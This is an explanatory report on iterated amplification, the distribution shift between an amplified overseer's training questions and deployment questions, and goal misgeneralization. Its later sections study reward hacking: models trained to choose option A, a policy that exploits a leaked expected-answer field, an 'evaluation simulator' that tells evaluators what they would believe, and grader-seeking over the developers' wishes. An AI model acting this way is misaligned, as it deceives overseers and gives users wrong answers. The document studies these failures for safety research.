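# Distribution shift between the questions an amplified overseer answers and the questions its distilled model faces

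## Iterated amplification and where its training questions come from

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI model to answer questions that are too hard for a person to answer or grade alone. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and assembles an answer from the replies. Training then adjusts the model until it gives the same answer directly. With help from the improved model, the person can take on somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported OpenAI's first experiments with the method.

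The model learns only from questions that the person and the helpers worked through. It then receives different questions, both in use and as a helper in the next round. Whether its answers remain good on these questions depends on factors that the training step does not check.

### Why people cannot label the hardest questions

Training a model on a task requires a training signal, a way of telling good outputs from bad. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can count the score in a game of Go or check whether a list of numbers is in order. A person can label a photograph or judge how well a system performed a task. Neither can supply a signal for the design of a complicated transit system or for every detail of a large computer network's security.

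There are ways around this, but none are good. One could build the transit system and see how it performs, but each data point would take ten years. One could also train on an easily measured proxy for the real goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, where a model under strong pressure to earn high ratings may do so by manipulating users.

Sometimes the obstacle is cost. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that a contract of several thousand pages does what the client wanted, so even one labelled example would be prohibitively expensive.

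Iterated amplification works without the missing signal by making two assumptions, which OpenAI states openly: a person who cannot do or judge a whole task can still identify its smaller parts, and can do very small instances of the task. Someone asked to defend a collection of servers and routers could consider attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, then how the two might interact. Further splitting eventually leads to questions a person can answer, such as whether a specific line in a log file looks suspicious.

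### Amplification and distillation

The overseer is the person or system whose answers serve as training labels. Amplification gives a human overseer several copies of the current model as helpers, which together form a stronger overseer called the amplified overseer. This step only needs to produce a small improvement. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, the single copy can still learn from their joint answers.

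The next step, distillation, trains a model to give the amplified overseer's answers without the intermediate steps. The loop needs this step because amplified answers are slow. Each one takes a person's attention and several calls to the model, and if the helpers also split their questions among helpers, and so on, the work would grow exponentially with depth. The distilled model answers in a single call, so the next round can build on it. If all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

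Distillation trains the model to copy the overseer's answers but not its method. The model may reach them quite differently, for instance with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues want to allow this, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than solving it in one go. But as a result, agreement with the overseer's answers is no evidence that the model reaches them for the same reasons.

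The nearest relative of the loop is the training of AlphaZero, a program for Go and chess. There, a search procedure uses a neural network to find better moves than the network would pick alone, and the network then learns to pick those moves. AlphaZero has the rules of the game to define winning, however, and iterated amplification has no outside standard of that kind. What counts as a good answer lies only in how the human chooses subquestions and combines the replies. (The name has since spread to looser relatives. VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models* applies "iterated distillation and amplification" to a scheme in which a model spends extra computation on a solution and then learns the improved reasoning.)

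### The four processes

The 2018 implementation runs four processes in parallel, using a human, H, and a model, X. The two processes that collect answers draw their questions from the same source, 𝒟.

The first process samples a question from 𝒟 and has the human answer it with the model's help. The human asks a subquestion, the model replies, and after a fixed number of these exchanges the human gives a final answer. The system records every decision. The second process uses these records to train another model, the human predictor H′, to predict the human's subquestions and final answers.

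In the third process, the predictor stands in for the human. The system samples fresh questions from 𝒟, the predictor splits each one into subquestions, X answers those, and the predictor combines X's answers into a final answer. The fourth process trains X on the resulting question-answer pairs by supervised learning.

The predictor is there to save human time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which takes far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. It needs continual retraining because X's replies change as X improves, so old records stop resembling the predictor's new inputs. This is a small version, inside the loop, of the distribution shift this report covers, and Christiano and colleagues deal with it by collecting new records throughout training.

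At the start, X answers at random, so it can't help the human. The human can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. The human can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too.

### One question worked through

A permutation σ maps each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same one. σᵏ(x) is the result of starting at x and applying σ k times. One of the paper's tasks is to find σᵏ(x) for k from 2 to 63, in permutations of up to 64 elements.

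Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1, and the question is σ⁸(1). The overseer asks the model for σ⁴(1) instead of following the chain for eight steps, and a model that has learned fourth powers returns 5. The overseer then asks for σ⁴(5) and gets 7. Four applications followed by four more make eight, so σ⁸(1) is 7, and that question and answer become a training example. After enough such examples, the model gives eighth powers in one step, and the overseer can use it to compute sixteenth powers.

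An odd power needs one further application of σ. The overseer gets this by asking what the paper calls a primitive question, such as "What is σ(x)?", which the system answers immediately and correctly from the data. Primitive questions are also enough to compute squares and cubes, so the progression to higher powers can start before the model has learned anything.

Errors accumulate from lower powers to higher ones. If the model were right 95% of the time on fourth powers, and its mistakes were independent, the overseer would receive two correct replies only about 90% of the time when working out eighth powers. In the experiments, the amplified overseer was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was one level below, and the model was always less accurate than the overseer it was copying.

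### What the experiments found

For each of five toy tasks, the researchers replaced the human with an algorithm they wrote to split questions into subquestions. They counted how often they had to call this algorithm during training.

| Task | What the model has to find | Calls to the splitting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | The result of applying a permutation k times | 7,000 |
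| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable in a chain of assignments | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label attached to the part of a graph containing a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a directed graph | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

Christiano and colleagues reported that iterated amplification needed tens of thousands of examples, and fewer than ten thousand for two of the tasks, while ordinary supervised learning from correct answers needed tens of millions. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at most a modest increase in training steps over supervised learning, and used about twice as much computation per question.

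These figures are not directly comparable, because the thousands are demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the replies, whereas the millions are finished answers. X still trained on a very large number of finished answers, with several thousand questions in each batch by the end and at least 100,000 batches per run, but X and the predictor generated those answers between them. The method saves the overseer's labour, which is the scarce resource if the overseer is a person.

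The tasks also had right answers that were easy to compute, so the researchers could tell that training had worked. They say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) later used human labellers in a related scheme. They wrote and compared summaries of short passages from novels, then summaries of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Versions of GPT-3 wrote the lower-level summaries they worked from. About 5% of the resulting book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. A fixed rule cut the books into chunks, so this study also did not show how well people can do the splitting.

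### What the training loss measures

𝒟 is a probability distribution that gives each question's chance of coming up. For the permutation task, the researchers built it by picking one of five ranges for k with equal probability (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63) and then a value uniformly within that range. An eighth power therefore comes up once in forty questions on average, and a fourth power, which the overseer needs for the eighth, once in twenty. The researchers chose this distribution so that subquestions would also come up reasonably often.

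Questions are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each is drawn separately at random from the same distribution. Much of people's confidence in machine learning depends on this condition holding across both the training questions and the questions a model faces in use.

The training loss is a single number for how far the model's answers fall from the labels, averaged over the training examples:

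L = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(X(Qᵢ), Aᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, Qᵢ is a question, Aᵢ is the amplified overseer's answer to it, and ℓ is the penalty for the mismatch between that answer and the model's. Training changes the model to reduce L. A model can reduce L by memorising the training examples, so a careful developer also measures the loss on labelled questions kept out of training. If those questions are IID draws from 𝒟, this held-out loss is a fair estimate of how the model will do on further draws from 𝒟.

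The measured error rate is an estimate for 𝒟 only, and each kind of question counts in proportion to how often it comes up. A model that got all eighth powers wrong and everything else right would show an error rate of 2.5%. A kind of question that never comes up has no effect on the loss.

If the overseer had answered only questions with k below 32, at least two functions would fit every label. One applies σ exactly k times. The other drops the top binary digit of k, the digit worth 32, and applies σ the number of times given by the remaining digits. The model in the paper receives k in binary, and that digit is always zero below 32, so dropping it doesn't change the result. The functions differ at k = 40, where, with the permutation above, the first gives σ⁴⁰(1) = 1 and the second gives σ⁸(1) = 7. No amount of additional training on powers below 32 would distinguish them.

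Which function the model learns depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to pick some of the functions that fit the data over others. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes a bias towards simple functions in neural networks and finds that even modestly weakening it can make performance much worse. This bias helps explain why networks generalise at all, but it doesn't tell us which function the model will learn in the example, because it is hard to say whether ignoring a digit or treating all digits alike is simpler for a network. Developers also cannot yet choose the bias at will, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states that there is no good theory of how to design inductive biases that guarantee the desired generalisation.

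Inductive bias would not matter if training reached its ideal limit. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes that limit for iterated amplification as a vast tree of humans consulting one another. To reach it, the model would have to predict the amplified overseer perfectly on every possible input, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. An argument that the tree of humans would give good answers is therefore about a model trained with labels for every question it could be asked.

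Theorists have been slow to study the finite case. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debate, a related method in which two models argue before a human judge. They observe that research on overseeing stronger models has mostly focused on checking that a model computes the right function, and has largely ignored how the model learns it.

In iterated amplification, training measures the model's loss on labelled questions, which are those the overseer has answered. The distilled model then answers deployment questions, which come from users and from the overseer when it uses the model as a helper in the next round. When labelled and deployment questions occur with different probabilities, there is a distribution shift, and a low loss on the labelled questions is no longer enough to predict how the model will behave on the deployment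 questions. It may answer them badly, or it may competently pursue a goal that nobody intended.

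## How deployment questions differ from those the overseer answered

Deployment questions can differ from the labelled ones in five ways. Users may ask things the designers never sampled. The overseer may ask the model subquestions that the training set lacks. The helpers improve between rounds, which changes a question's correct label. The model's own answers alter the inputs it meets later. And a question enters training only if the overseer managed to answer it. Several of these usually occur together, but they need different fixes, and collecting more data in the same way fixes only some of them.

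### Users ask other things than the designers sampled

Suppose a company trains a legal assistant on questions its lawyers wrote, mostly about leases and employment contracts, and then finds that one user question in twenty is about immigration. The frequencies of the questions have changed, but the right answer to each is the same. This is called covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a difference in the input distributions while the distribution of outputs for any given input stays the same. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that it arises naturally when people collect training data for generic use.

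The shift can reduce accuracy even within one subject. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, cite a test on school mathematics in which the best model solved 76% of new problems that resembled its training problems, but 50% of problems with quantities outside its training range. That model was tiny by present standards, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current systems.

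To make this exact, let p_train(q) be the probability of question q in training, p_deploy(q) its probability in use, and e(q) the chance that the model answers it wrongly. Then:

training error = Σ p_train(q) · e(q)

deployment error = Σ p_deploy(q) · e(q) = Σ p_train(q) · w(q) · e(q), where w(q) = p_deploy(q) / p_train(q)

Deployment error is training error with each question's contribution multiplied by w(q), the ratio of the question's probability in deployment to its probability in training. If this ratio never exceeds W, deployment error is at most W times training error.

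Say the legal assistant has a training error of 1%. Immigration questions make up 0.1% of training and 5% of deployment, and the model always gets them wrong. They contribute 0.1 percentage points of the training error. The other 0.9 points come from the remaining 99.9% of questions, so the model's error rate on those is about 0.9%. If those questions keep their relative frequencies in deployment:

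deployment error ≈ 5% × 1 + 95% × 0.009 ≈ 5.9%

The ratio for immigration questions is 50, so the general bound guarantees only an error below 50%. The true error is much lower because questions this rare can account for at most a tenth of the training error.

A developer who knows the ratios can weight the errors on held-out questions by them to get an unbiased estimate of the deployment error. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes using the same correction to choose between models, since ordinary validation error is biased under covariate shift. But the estimate can be very noisy. A sample of 1,000 held-out questions contains one immigration question on average, and each one adds five percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is about 0.9% if the sample contains none, 5.9% if it contains one and 10.9% if it contains two, and the chance of none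 is 37%. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that, in general, a few examples with very large ratios can dominate the result, and that the method's guarantees require the squared ratio to have a finite average, which it often lacks in practice. Before release, the developer may also have no deployment questions from which to estimate the ratios.

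If p_train(q) is zero, the ratio is undefined and there are no training examples of q to reweight. Theorems in this area therefore often assume that anything with zero probability in training also has zero probability in deployment, a condition that *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) writes as P ≪ Q. If the lawyers had written no immigration questions, those questions could have added anything from zero to five points to the deployment error, and the training data could not have narrowed that range.

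### Subquestions missing from the training questions

In iterated amplification, the overseer also uses the model. An overseer comparing two transit designs may ask the model about interest rates on debt or the cost of disruption during construction. Christiano and colleagues list both questions in their breakdown of this task, but a designer collecting questions about transit might have left them out.

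Christiano and colleagues write that the method succeeds only if the question distribution 𝒟 is broad enough to cover both the questions people care about and all the subquestions that come up during amplification. In their experiments, they could start from a distribution that already met this condition. In a realistic setting, they write, a designer might start from a distribution 𝒟₀ of questions that are interesting in themselves, and would then have to construct 𝒟 by adding the subquestions of those questions, then the subquestions of the subquestions, and so on. These subquestions are hard to list in advance because a person chooses the next one after seeing the reply to the last.

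The permutation task shows what goes wrong when the list has a gap. Suppose the designers leave out only fourth powers (k = 4). The overseer needs fourth powers to work out the eighth and ninth, the eighth and ninth to work out powers 16 to 19, and those to work out powers 32 to 39. Fourth powers were 5% of the original questions, but the powers that depend on them were 15%.

The model receives exponents in binary, where 4 is 100 and 5 is 101. Suppose it has trained on the exponent 5 but never on 4, and treats the two alike. With the permutation used earlier (1 → 4 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 1), it then gives σ⁵(1), which is 1, when asked for σ⁴(1), which is 5. To find σ⁸(1), the overseer applies the fourth power twice. Because the first answer is 1, the overseer's second question is also σ⁴(1), and it records 1 as the answer to σ⁸(1) instead of 7.

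The model might also get fourth powers right, but if it got them wrong, no label would correct it. Leaving out all powers from 4 to 7 would be worse, because every power from 8 to 63 would then depend on subanswers the model was never trained to give.

The usual training figures may not show the problem. Christiano and colleagues moved on to larger permutations whenever the model predicted at least 85% of the answers in its dataset. That measures agreement with the overseer, and a model that has learned to return 1 for σ⁸(1) does agree. A consistent mistake produces labels that are as easy to learn as correct ones, whereas random answers to fourth powers would produce random labels that the model couldn't fit, and the loss would stay high.

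The distribution 𝒟 also determines how the model allocates its capacity, so adding every subquestion designers can think of would leave less for the questions that matter. Evans and colleagues' list of open research questions includes how to choose a distribution over sub-problems and whether there are any general principles for doing so.

### Labels that move as the helpers improve

Let Xₜ be the model in round t. The amplified overseer's answer to a question q is then:

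Aₜ(q) = Amplifyᴴ(Xₜ)(q)

After the next round of training, the overseer has better helpers, so its answer Aₜ₊₁(q) may differ from its earlier answer Aₜ(q). Suppose a designer asks whether a proposed station is safe. The overseer's helpers can only check the width of the exits, and it says yes. A round later, the helpers can estimate how a crowd would move through the building, and the overseer says no. The old label now trains the model towards an answer the current overseer would reject.

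A stale label is a different problem from covariate shift, because the question may be exactly as common in deployment as it was in training. The ratio of the two frequencies is then 1, so reweighting does not correct the stale label.

The 2018 implementation kept its labels up to date by training on each question-answer pair about ten times and then removing it from the dataset. The helpers were an average of the model's recent versions, taken over about 1,000 batches, so that the labels would not change sharply with every update. Christiano and colleagues say early experiments suggested that this made training more stable without slowing it much. They could replace discarded labels easily because the human predictor generated the new ones. If a person had to answer each question again, that would use up much of the labour that the method is meant to save.

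### Inputs shaped by the model's own answers

In the book-summarizing experiment, the model's summaries of short passages became its inputs at the next level up, so any change to the model also changed those inputs. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. After each round of training, rerunning the whole procedure gave the model inputs outside its earlier training distribution at every level above the passages. The effect was stronger later in a book and strongest near the top of the summary tree, where the inputs had passed through the model several times.

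Here the helpers' answers are part of the input, so when the helpers change, the questions change too. In the permutation task, the model being trained never sees the subanswers, so the same change gives an unchanged question a different label. Which of these two problems a designer faces therefore depends partly on what they put in the prompt.

Wu and colleagues responded by training in stages. They began with the opening passages of a book, added the first summary of summaries once the passage summaries looked reasonable, and then moved to the whole tree. They didn't measure the shift systematically, but they found that extra training on passages generally improved the ratings of summaries one level up.

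Their results on whether the shift is harmful are mixed. A model trained only on the first ten to thirteen passages of each book, plus the task of combining them, did about as well on full books as one trained on the whole tree, even though full books included levels it had never trained on. But the last model they trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and they suspect that auto-induced shift made training at the higher levels harder.

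The same thing happens to systems that learn to act by copying an expert. A driving program that drifts towards the edge of the road soon encounters views that the expert's demonstrations don't contain. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a remedy, dataset aggregation, in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into.

In iterated amplification, this shift may grow with each round. One commenter on *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano's 2018 offer of a prize for the best evidence that the approach would fail, pointed out that human training data covers people handling limited information in fairly normal circumstances, whereas later models would have to handle far more information, some of it produced in much stranger circumstances. Restricting what each helper sees would keep its inputs closer to the training data, but it would also rule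 out tasks that can't be done in small pieces, such as translating as well as a human translator.

### Questions selected by whether the overseer could answer them

Even a designer who samples questions from exactly the right distribution ends up with a skewed training set if the overseer can't answer all of them. Let a(q) be the probability that the overseer gives a usable answer to q, and let ā be the average of a(q) over all the questions sampled. If the unanswered questions drop out, then:

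p_train(q) = p_deploy(q) · a(q) / ā, and so w(q) = ā / a(q)

If an overseer is asked the same mix of questions as the deployed model, and answers 80% of them overall but only 2% of those about some obscure kind of trust, then questions about that kind of trust make up a 40 times larger share of deployment questions than of training questions. If the overseer never answers them, they don't appear in training at all. The ones the overseer leaves unanswered also tend to be the hard ones, which users have most reason to want help with.

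Questions the overseer fails to answer can also drop out of the measurements. In the 2018 experiments, the overseer returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. The researchers excluded these cases from the accuracy count because a model can easily learn to predict a question mark without mastering the task. That was sensible, but it meant the accuracy figure covered only questions the overseer had resolved.

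Choosing training questions automatically doesn't remove the limit. *Ask to Distill* (2026) describes a system that searches for the questions from which a small model can learn most from a larger one. In a test on writing code, two further rounds of this search added only 0.44 points to the gain from the first. The paper's hypothesis is that it becomes hard to find questions on which the two models still disagree but the larger one still gives useful guidance. The larger model was fixed in that experiment, whereas the amplified overseer can answer more questions after each round. At any given moment, though, users can ask questions the overseer can't answer, and no method of sampling questions can produce the missing labels.

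### What more data from the same source can cure

Getting more data from the same source means drawing more questions from the same 𝒟, with the same overseer and model version.

| Mismatch | Effect of more data from the same source |
|---|---|
| Users ask other things | Can help if the questions are rare in training, but not if they are absent |
| Subquestions are missing | No help until the designer adds them to 𝒟 |
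| The labels have moved | No help, because the overseer has to answer again with the current helpers |
| The model's answers have changed its inputs | Little help, because the training set needs inputs from the current model |
| The overseer couldn't answer | Can help if the overseer sometimes succeeds, but not if it always fails |

More data could work for the legal assistant. About ten of 10,000 labelled questions concern immigration, but a million would include about a thousand, which may be enough for the model to learn to answer them. The ratio would still be 50, but that would do no harm if the model answered those questions correctly.

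In most other cases the source has to change. Dataset aggregation and labelling a random sample of live questions both change it.

### How a wrong subanswer enters the next round's labels

A wrong answer to the overseer can become a training label, whereas one in deployment misleads one user. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes how this happens. The user combines the weaker system's answers into a guess, and the stronger system trains on that guess as an approximation of the correct answer.

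In the permutation example, the gap at k = 4 led the overseer to record 1 as the answer to σ⁸(1), and the model trains on that label. Later the overseer computes σ¹⁶(1) by applying σ⁸ twice, gets 1 both times, and records 1 instead of the correct answer, 4. It then uses this result to compute σ³²(1) and again records 1, when the correct answer is 2. The mistake has spread to questions that are well represented in training. If the developers noticed poor results on sixteenth powers and collected more of them, they would get more wrong labels.

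Errors can also build up without any gap in coverage. Suppose the overseer always combines subanswers correctly, the model reproduces the overseer's answer 99% of the time, each question above the lowest level needs two subanswers, and errors are independent. Accuracy at each level is then 0.99 times the square of the accuracy one level below. Over the five levels of the permutation task, it falls from 99% to 97%, 93%, 86% and 73%.

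The actual experiments avoided this decline because accuracy at the lower levels kept rising and the system kept generating new labels for the levels above. When the model got better at fourth powers, the next batch of labels for eighth powers improved too. Errors caused by wrong lower-level answers therefore fade as training continues, but an error caused by a missing subquestion can last indefinitely because the model never trains on a correct answer to that subquestion.

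Wu and colleagues describe a lowest-level summary that misread a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*. In the passage, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Labellers judged each higher-level summary only against the summaries it was made from, so they would have counted one that repeated the proposal as accurate. Ratings for whole books were significantly lower than ratings for any of the steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

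Using fewer steps gives errors less chance to grow but makes each step harder. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) measured this trade-off in models that reason step by step. Training on only some of the steps made the factor by which errors grow along the chain 92 and 181 times smaller, but increased the error at each step. An overseer who splits questions into a few large pieces faces a similar trade-off.

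The overseer can also check the replies. In the shortest-path task, the splitting algorithm asked the model for the first point on the route and tested whether that point was directly connected to the start. If it wasn't, the algorithm returned a question mark. This check stopped impossible answers, but a connected point on a longer route would still pass.

A commenter in the prize discussion suggested putting a problem to the helpers in several different ways and looking for disagreement. With the missing fourth powers, an overseer who also worked out σ⁸(1) by applying σ⁵ to 1 and then σ³ to the result would have got 7 and noticed the conflict. Asking several copies the same question would not have helped, because every copy would have returned 1. A second route helps only if the overseer knows one and the model doesn't make a matching mistake along it.

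Evans and colleagues suggest using the model's own confidence. Distillation errors will usually be larger on inputs outside the training distribution, but a well-calibrated model, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, could recognise when it was likely to fail and hand the question back to the slower amplified process. Another commenter in the prize discussion doubted that this could work over many rounds. The range of questions widens as the system becomes more capable, so nobody can train a detector in an early round on the questions that will come up in a later one. The commenter also calculated what many rounds would require. If round i lets through a serious mistake with probability pᵢ, the chance of completing n rounds without one is:

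(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If every pᵢ is 1%, this falls to about 37% after 100 rounds. It can stay above a fixed positive level over any number of rounds only if the pᵢ shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, but a widening range of questions pushes them up.

Christiano replied that the comment partly misdescribed the method, which handles unfamiliar questions mainly by breaking them into simpler ones. But he agreed that the distribution shifts as amplification proceeds, and that the method needs a guarantee about questions nobody can yet sample. He hoped this guarantee could be narrower than the calculation assumes. A model could guess wrongly about what people want, as long as it treated the guess as provisional and did nothing irreversible based on it. The guarantee would only have to rule out a failure to do this in every round, which Christiano thought "might well be the diciest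 part of the scheme".

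## Goal misgeneralization: several goals that fit the same answers

A model may fail obviously on an unfamiliar question by producing nonsense or a random guess. In goal misgeneralization, the model still answers fluently and competently, but it pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. Any of the shifts described above can cause this, because two goals can lead to the same answers on all the labelled questions but different answers on the rest.

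### A definition based on behaviour

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that two versions of a network can both score well in training yet behave differently on new inputs. Which version training produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, for instance the network's random initial parameter values.

To say when such a difference is a difference in goals, they define two terms. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a few more training examples, makes it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs in a new setting if:

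- the model is capable of the intended task there,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The capability condition rules out plain incompetence. In one of their examples, an agent in a 3D world learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is plain incompetence. When they instead swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles and followed this bot from penalty to penalty. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe the penalties.

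The function from the permutation task that drops the top binary digit of k is a borderline case. For σ⁴⁰(1), it returns σ⁸(1), so it fails at the intended task but performs a different one perfectly. Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on how many examples with k above 31 it would take to correct the model. If it took as many as the model needed to learn the whole task, the model would simply be incompetent at those values of k.

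A flawed specification is a separate fault, in which the training feedback itself is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. If an overseer approves persuasive wrong answers and the model goes on producing them, the model has generalized consistently with its labels. In goal misgeneralization, the labels are correct but consistent with more than one goal.

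Telling these two faults apart requires knowing what the labels were. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. If the training data contained few harmful requests, "provide an informative answer" would have fitted the data as well as the intended goal. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one.

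### The coin and the redundant question

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested it on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

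To state formally that such an agent still pursues something, they compare two explanations of its path τ through the level. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function R. The other is that it is a "device", following some fixed policy d that nobody optimized for anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible reward functions or policies with prior weights η:

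p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The agent misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). Shah and colleagues' definition also applies outside reinforcement learning (training by reward), but it adds the requirement that the model be able to do the intended task.

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the goal in training but not later. Both are easy to meet. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But the designers could do this only because they knew which two goals to separate and could reward the right one once they had separated them.

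Shah and colleagues found a case in a language model that involved no reward. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. With one or three unknowns, the model asked the right number of questions. When the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, 8. It could evidently do the sum, and its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first. They designed many of their cases to show goal misgeneralization, so the cases are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

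### Four policies that fit one set of labels

Suppose a distilled model estimates how many minutes it would take to empty an underground station in a fire. The labelled questions all concern shallow stations. The amplified overseer gets the right figure for these stations by working out how a crowd would move through the exits. Each question comes with the designer's report, which contains the same figure. The developers enter the overseer's figure in an "expected answer" field, which the model normally can't see. A scoring program then compares the model's answer with the figure in that field.

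A user then asks about a deep station. Smoke would close one of its stairways, but the overseer's helpers would miss this. The designer's report puts the time at 4 minutes. The attached files also accidentally include the expected-answer field, which contains a draft target of 5 minutes.

| Policy | Answer on the labelled questions | Answer for the deep station |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as this overseer would | The overseer's figure | 6 minutes |
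| Answer as a better-informed overseer would | The overseer's figure | 11 minutes |
| Answer whatever the scoring program would accept | The overseer's figure | 5 minutes |
| Repeat the designer's figure | The overseer's figure | 4 minutes |

All four policies have a training loss of zero, and a million more shallow stations would not change that. The user wants to hear 11 minutes. A model that answers 6 has done what distillation trained it to do, but it has misgeneralized if the developers wanted the true figure and it could have worked out the effect of the smoke. If it couldn't have, its answer is a failure of capability.

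A model that gives the answers a better-informed overseer would give fits the labels only while the labels are right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a model trained on an engineer's verdicts to say whether computer code is correct. It compares an honest agent, which reports what it considers most probable, with an "evaluation simulator", which reports what the evaluator would believe. If the engineer is always right in training, both fit the labels, but they give different answers about code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

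They prove two results about "robustly capable" agents, which do as well as possible on the training objective under a given range of shifts. First, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. In the station example, a few labelled stations where the overseer had overlooked smoke would count against the 11-minute policy and in favour of the 6-minute one. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may still produce the simulator.

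An amplified overseer should make fewer mistakes than a person alone, but the second result applies as long as there is any kind of question on which it would err. The theorem says only that training may produce the simulator. It assumes that the training method has no preference among agents that do equally well, whereas real methods have an inductive bias. (Some researchers argue that this bias favours pleasing the grader because that is the simpler policy.)

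### Correct labels, wrong policy

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes an experiment similar in form to CoinRun, but with language models that answer multiple-choice mathematics questions. In training, each school problem had four answer options, and the correct one was always in position A. Every training reward was therefore correct, but it fitted both "solve the problem" and "choose A". The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct option in random positions.

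Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% on the test after training with shuffled options. After training with the answer always at A, it scored 31% and chose A 94% of the time. Blind guessing would score 25%. Many of the models could still do the mathematics. Another language model judged that in about 66% of cases, Qwen2.5-3B's written reasoning supported the correct answer but Qwen2.5-3B selected a wrong option. The rate was 19% under a stricter check, which looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning. After training with shuffled options, the two rates were 6% and zero.

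The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after training with shuffled options. On a single question with a harmful option and an honest one, it picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was A and never when it was B. The larger Qwen2.5 models received the same misleading rewards but stayed accurate throughout. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models learn the shortcut. Another 200 training steps with shuffled options removed the habit in some of the affected models, but others still chose A too often.

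The policy of answering whatever the grader would accept is harder to detect, because it gives the right answer wherever the grader rewards the right answer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. A model that follows its developers' wishes should shift its behaviour towards what the leadership prefers in its documents, while one that follows the grader should shift towards what the grader rewards.

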